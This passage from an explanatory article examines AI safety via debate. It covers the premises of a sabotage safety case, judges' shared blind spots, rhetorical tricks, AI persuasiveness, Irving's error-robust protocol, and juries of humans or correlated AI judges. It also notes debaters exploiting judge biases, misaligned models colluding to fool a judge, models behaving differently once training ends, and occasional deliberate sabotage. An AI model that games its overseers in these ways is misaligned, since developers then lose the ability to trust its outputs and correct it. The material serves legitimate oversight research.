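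The premise also requires the simulated judge to imitate people accurately and those people to be free of large systematic errors, but the experiments provide little evidence on either requirement. Google DeepMind's judge was a language model that nobody had tested against human judges in these debates, and Carro and colleagues had found that people and AI judges respond differently to the same debates. The short critiques also did not test whether the method can handle obfuscated arguments.

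None of the training experiments tests the third premise. In the sketch, debate continues while the company uses the system, with every answer and action subject to debate and regular retraining on the results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead drop the critic once training ends. Without further training, a model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks or behave differently once it detects that training is over.

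The fourth premise depends mainly on what the system can do from inside the data centre. Suppose it takes 500 actions per session with a 1% error rate, and sabotaging the research would take 20 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one session is less than one in a million. But a system that took only harmful actions in one session out of every hundred, and none in the others, would have the same average error rate. Resetting the data centre makes coordination harder, though UK AISI recognises that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

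The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them. UK AISI says the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. The argument also wouldn't cover uses where a single error could be catastrophic.

Debate training also assumes that the debaters compete with each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and using debate training to keep them that way. The experiments so far started with ordinary models, so they don't show whether debate could correct models that already cooperate against the judge.

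### Use on released models

Neither Anthropic's 2023 update nor Google DeepMind's paper and post report using debate to train a released model. Google DeepMind's team presents its work as an early step and wants to try debate next on tasks without clear answers. Training with debate also takes more steps to reach peak accuracy and is harder to keep stable.

The data company Scale already uses debate to check training data, according to its *Building Autoraters*. Two models solve a problem independently, then debate if they disagree with each other or with a human expert's answer. A third model gives the verdict. Scale says that adding this check to its existing human review could catch 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. The debaters check answers that will later train other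 models, but Scale doesn't describe training the debaters themselves to win debates.

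## Errors that judges share, and juries as a remedy

Debate can work with a judge who makes mistakes, provided the mistakes are random. A careless judge will sometimes side with a liar, but the liar can't predict when, so the honest debater still wins more often. Repeating the judgment and taking the majority answer also helps, because independent mistakes tend to be outvoted. But a judge with a misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, and a debater who knows about the misconception can exploit it in every debate where it helps.

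### Steering towards the judge's blind spots

In the debate about prime numbers, Alice could win by steering the argument to 91, the only number that the judge got wrong. The same tactic works when the judge's errors are scattered over many questions. Suppose a judge is always wrong on the same 1% of small questions, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 500 of them. If chance picked the final question, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But the probability that at least one of the 500 is a blind spot is

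1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

This overstates the liar's freedom, since the opponent also steers and only errors that favour the lie are useful.

Because training reinforces whatever wins, it can lead models to exploit judges' blind spots even when nobody is looking for them. Kenton and colleagues saw this when their critics learned to exploit the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that, in research done by AI agents, optimisation removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those the reviewers are least likely to notice.

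Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It can improve the verdicts of a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out, but it worsens those of a judge who welcomes anything that confirms the bias, because debaters then have a reason to appeal to it. Debate might therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, because the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

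An experiment has to use skilled debaters to show whether the winning strategy is honest. Honest debaters might beat beginners who lie badly, but practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

### Rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four tricks on 369 people. Two AI debaters argued about a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote the argument and rebuttal of either the honest or the dishonest debater to use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or anchoring (getting the judge to rely too heavily on early information).

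The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. If honest debaters normally won 55% of the time, a shift of the average size would lower that to about 46%, and training would then favour lying.

Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches as they were in the original debate, however, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or the padding. They also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The result shows that people are vulnerable to tricks that go unanswered. These four tricks may have less effect in a real debate than the result suggests, but a debater trained on human verdicts might also find more effective ones.

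Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may be an advantage, or the two stories in which the honest side went first may have been easier. These explanations are hard to separate because there were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order.

### When AI persuades better than people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems are already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. In the first, 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, tried to persuade people to support policy positions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points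 on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters in the first experiment. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

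These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They give good reason to worry about cases where a person questions a single AI system and then decides whether to believe it, but they don't show that a liar would beat an equally persuasive opponent.

A simple model helps to separate persuasiveness from bias. Suppose the log-odds that the honest debater wins are

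(s₁ − s₂) + t − b

where s₁ and s₂ are the persuasive skills of the honest debater and the liar, t is the advantage that the judge's reasoning gives to the truth, and b is the pull of a bias towards the lie. Equal skills cancel out, however high they are. If t is 1 and the judge has no bias, the honest debater wins 73% of the time. If b is 1.5, the honest debater wins only 38% of the time, and making both debaters more persuasive doesn't change this.

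In practice, skill may affect t and b as well. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, which suggests skill can increase t. But a more skilled liar may be better at finding the judge's biases. Limiting the length of speeches, as most debate experiments have done, would remove much of the advantage AI gets from volume.

### A protocol for errors in unknown places

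Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make debate safe even when the judge has unknown blind spots. He represents people as a function H that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question x. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody needs to know which ones.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also choose a set of questions on which he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The set can contain at most a share ε of the questions, measured by μ.

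Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule people on 100 of them. Alice claims that most of 1,000 clinical results favour a drug, and people judge each result separately.

| Results that really favour the drug | What people would say | After Bob's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 700 in favour | At least 600 in favour, so Alice wins |
| 450 | 530 in favour, because of a shared misconception | 450 or fewer in favour, so Bob wins |

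In the first case, Bob can use his power dishonestly but can't change the outcome. In the second, he cancels the 80 answers that people got wrong. If Alice's case had depended on a single result, Bob could have overruled it even though people had judged it correctly. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any share ε of the questions. Like prover-estimator debate, this protocol fails to establish true claims that have only fragile support.

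The choice of μ is a serious problem. People might be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, yet wrong on most of the strange questions that trained debaters bring them, because those strange questions could all fall within that one in 1,000. A developer can easily observe which questions debates actually reach and could measure errors on those instead, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

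Bob also can't write a rule covering every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, Cliff says whether to overrule it, and the software then resets him so he can't adapt to earlier questions. Testing Cliff on a sample from μ shows whether he overrules people too often. Cliff must have worked out much of his strategy before the debate begins, which Irving accepts could be very hard.

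### How large is ε?

A commenter on the post, Wei Dai, asked how to set ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving suggested two ways. On some questions, a team of experts with more time can produce better answers, which give some idea of the error rate if μ is known. Otherwise, a developer could keep raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate at which the system remains useful, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

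Wei Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough for this protocol. His analogy replaces the human judge with an oracle that always answers correctly whether a computer program ever stops. Alice and Bob argue about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob can overrule all of them without exceeding his limit, and Alice loses unless she can settle the question herself.

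Irving's reply didn't address this analogy. The analogy depends on Bob choosing what to overrule after he sees the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't target one program, but he would then have to anticipate people's errors on every subject. Measuring ε only on questions related to the topic would also limit him, though someone would have to decide which questions are related.

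Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are close to random, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. The model uses a single ε for both kinds of error and assumes that a person's error rate is fixed, though the debaters may be able to raise it.

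### The arithmetic of juries

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, proposes using several human judges instead of one. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer towards a single judge's blind spots, and that a jury partly remedies this if its members tend to make different mistakes. If they share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

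Irving and Askell had made the same point using Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each of seven jurors is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7

Here k is the number of jurors who are right, and C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from seven. If each juror has a p = 60% chance of being right, the four terms are 29.0%, 26.1%, 13.1% and 2.8%, so the majority is right 71% of the time. If a shared misconception makes each juror only 40% likely to be right, the majority is right 29% of the time.

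| Jurors | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

An ordinary test could easily miss a misconception that jurors share. Suppose jurors are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, where they share a misconception. Each juror averages 60%, and a jury of seven averages 70%, almost the same as a jury whose members are right 60% of the time on every question. But if a debater can steer every debate towards the misconception, the jury is right only 29% of the time, whereas a single juror is right 40% of the time.

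A jury can greatly reduce errors when its members have different blind spots. If seven jurors are each always wrong on 1% of questions, like the judge described earlier, and their blind spots are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about one question in three million. In about one debate in 6,000, a debater who can reach 500 questions would find one that the majority gets wrong. But if all seven jurors share a tenth of their blind spots, the jury is wrong on at least 0.1% of questions, and the debater finds one of those in 39% of debates. Adding more jurors wouldn't reduce that figure.

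Jurors from many backgrounds can still share the error that matters. For example, researchers who judge debates about whether a new safety method works may all want it to work.

In a later paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to judge hacking. Carro and colleagues report that they argue a jury has to be reliable in the worst case a debater can reach, which an average over assigned questions doesn't measure. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of three gained about as much from voting as independent jurors would, but the debaters defended assigned statements rather than searching for questions that most people get wrong.

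### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large panels, but their errors are often strongly correlated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 when one judge's errors tell you nothing about another's and 1 when the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the average error of K judges, each wrong with probability e, as

e(1 − e) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

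If K judges make independent errors, the variance shrinks in proportion to K. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to only about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated ρ by having the same model judge each item several times. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons between two responses, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax family. Five votes together from the smallest Qwen3 model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

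Some correlation between errors is unavoidable when one model votes repeatedly. But juries of different models also did worse than Yang and colleagues would have expected if the errors were independent, so using several companies' models isn't enough to make them independent. The models may have learned from similar text, and they all received the same prompt.

*SLMJury* found almost no gain from combining its five best judges in groups of three. The best of the ten possible juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Picking jurors with different weaknesses might help more, but this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, which nobody knows when the correct answers are unknown. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best individual judge outperformed the whole panel, because weaker judges who made similar mistakes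 could outvote it.

A judge's confidence doesn't necessarily reveal the errors it shares with other judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three leading language models was the same wrong answer. The researchers picked these cases because one model failed on them, so the result doesn't show how often judges share errors in general. It is also possible that some of the reference answers are wrong, since the judges agreed with each other against them. But across seven sets of ratings, no jury was clearly more accurate than its best member.

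### Choosing and training judges

Since a jury amplifies its members' ability, choosing better members should help. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", named after superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Forecasters also improved with practice, and brief training in probability still helped them a year or two later. Nobody knows whether skill at judging debates also carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't, judges' good results on questions with known answers would be weak evidence of their accuracy on questions without known answers.

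Irving and Askell suggest comparing candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Comparing candidates with one another is the easiest because it needs no answer key, and Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly this way. But it favors candidates who share the majority's misconceptions, so it could produce a jury whose members are each accurate but nearly always make their mistakes on the same questions. Using an answer key avoids this problem, at least for the subjects it covers.

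Training could teach judges to spot manipulation. In the detective experiment, the 88 people who correctly named the side using a trick had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the trick led people to discount the argument. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to accuse a side they have just rejected. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited motive or opportunity. A checklist that directs attention to physical evidence might help, although the judges who cited it may just have been better at the task.

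Debaters may also need to know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between computer scientists in which a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding and so didn't correct it. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. Such questions give an honest debater a chance to correct a misconception, but they also reveal it to a dishonest debater.

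### Declining to rule

A judge who is unsure can refuse to give a verdict. Irving and Askell think this is usually a safe fallback for important long-term decisions, since people can delay and gather more information. But some decisions can't wait, such as which way to steer around an obstacle when a car's brakes have failed.

Letting judges abstain when they are unsure can make the remaining verdicts more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' combined results for people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75% but discarded nearly three-quarters of them. Confidence is also easy to inflate. Recchia and colleagues found that research made people more confident in a model's wrong answers.

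A jury could decline to rule unless at least six of its seven members agree. If the jurors are independent and each is right 60% of the time, they reach a verdict in 18% of cases, and 89% of those verdicts are right. If a shared misconception lowers each juror's accuracy to 40%, they reach a verdict just as often, but 89% of their verdicts are wrong. Near-unanimity is therefore good evidence only if there is some other reason to think the jurors don't share a misconception.

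The rule also makes it easier for a dishonest critic to block a correct answer. If nobody uses an answer when the jury reaches no verdict, the critic only has to confuse two or three jurors, rather than convince a majority that the answer is wrong.
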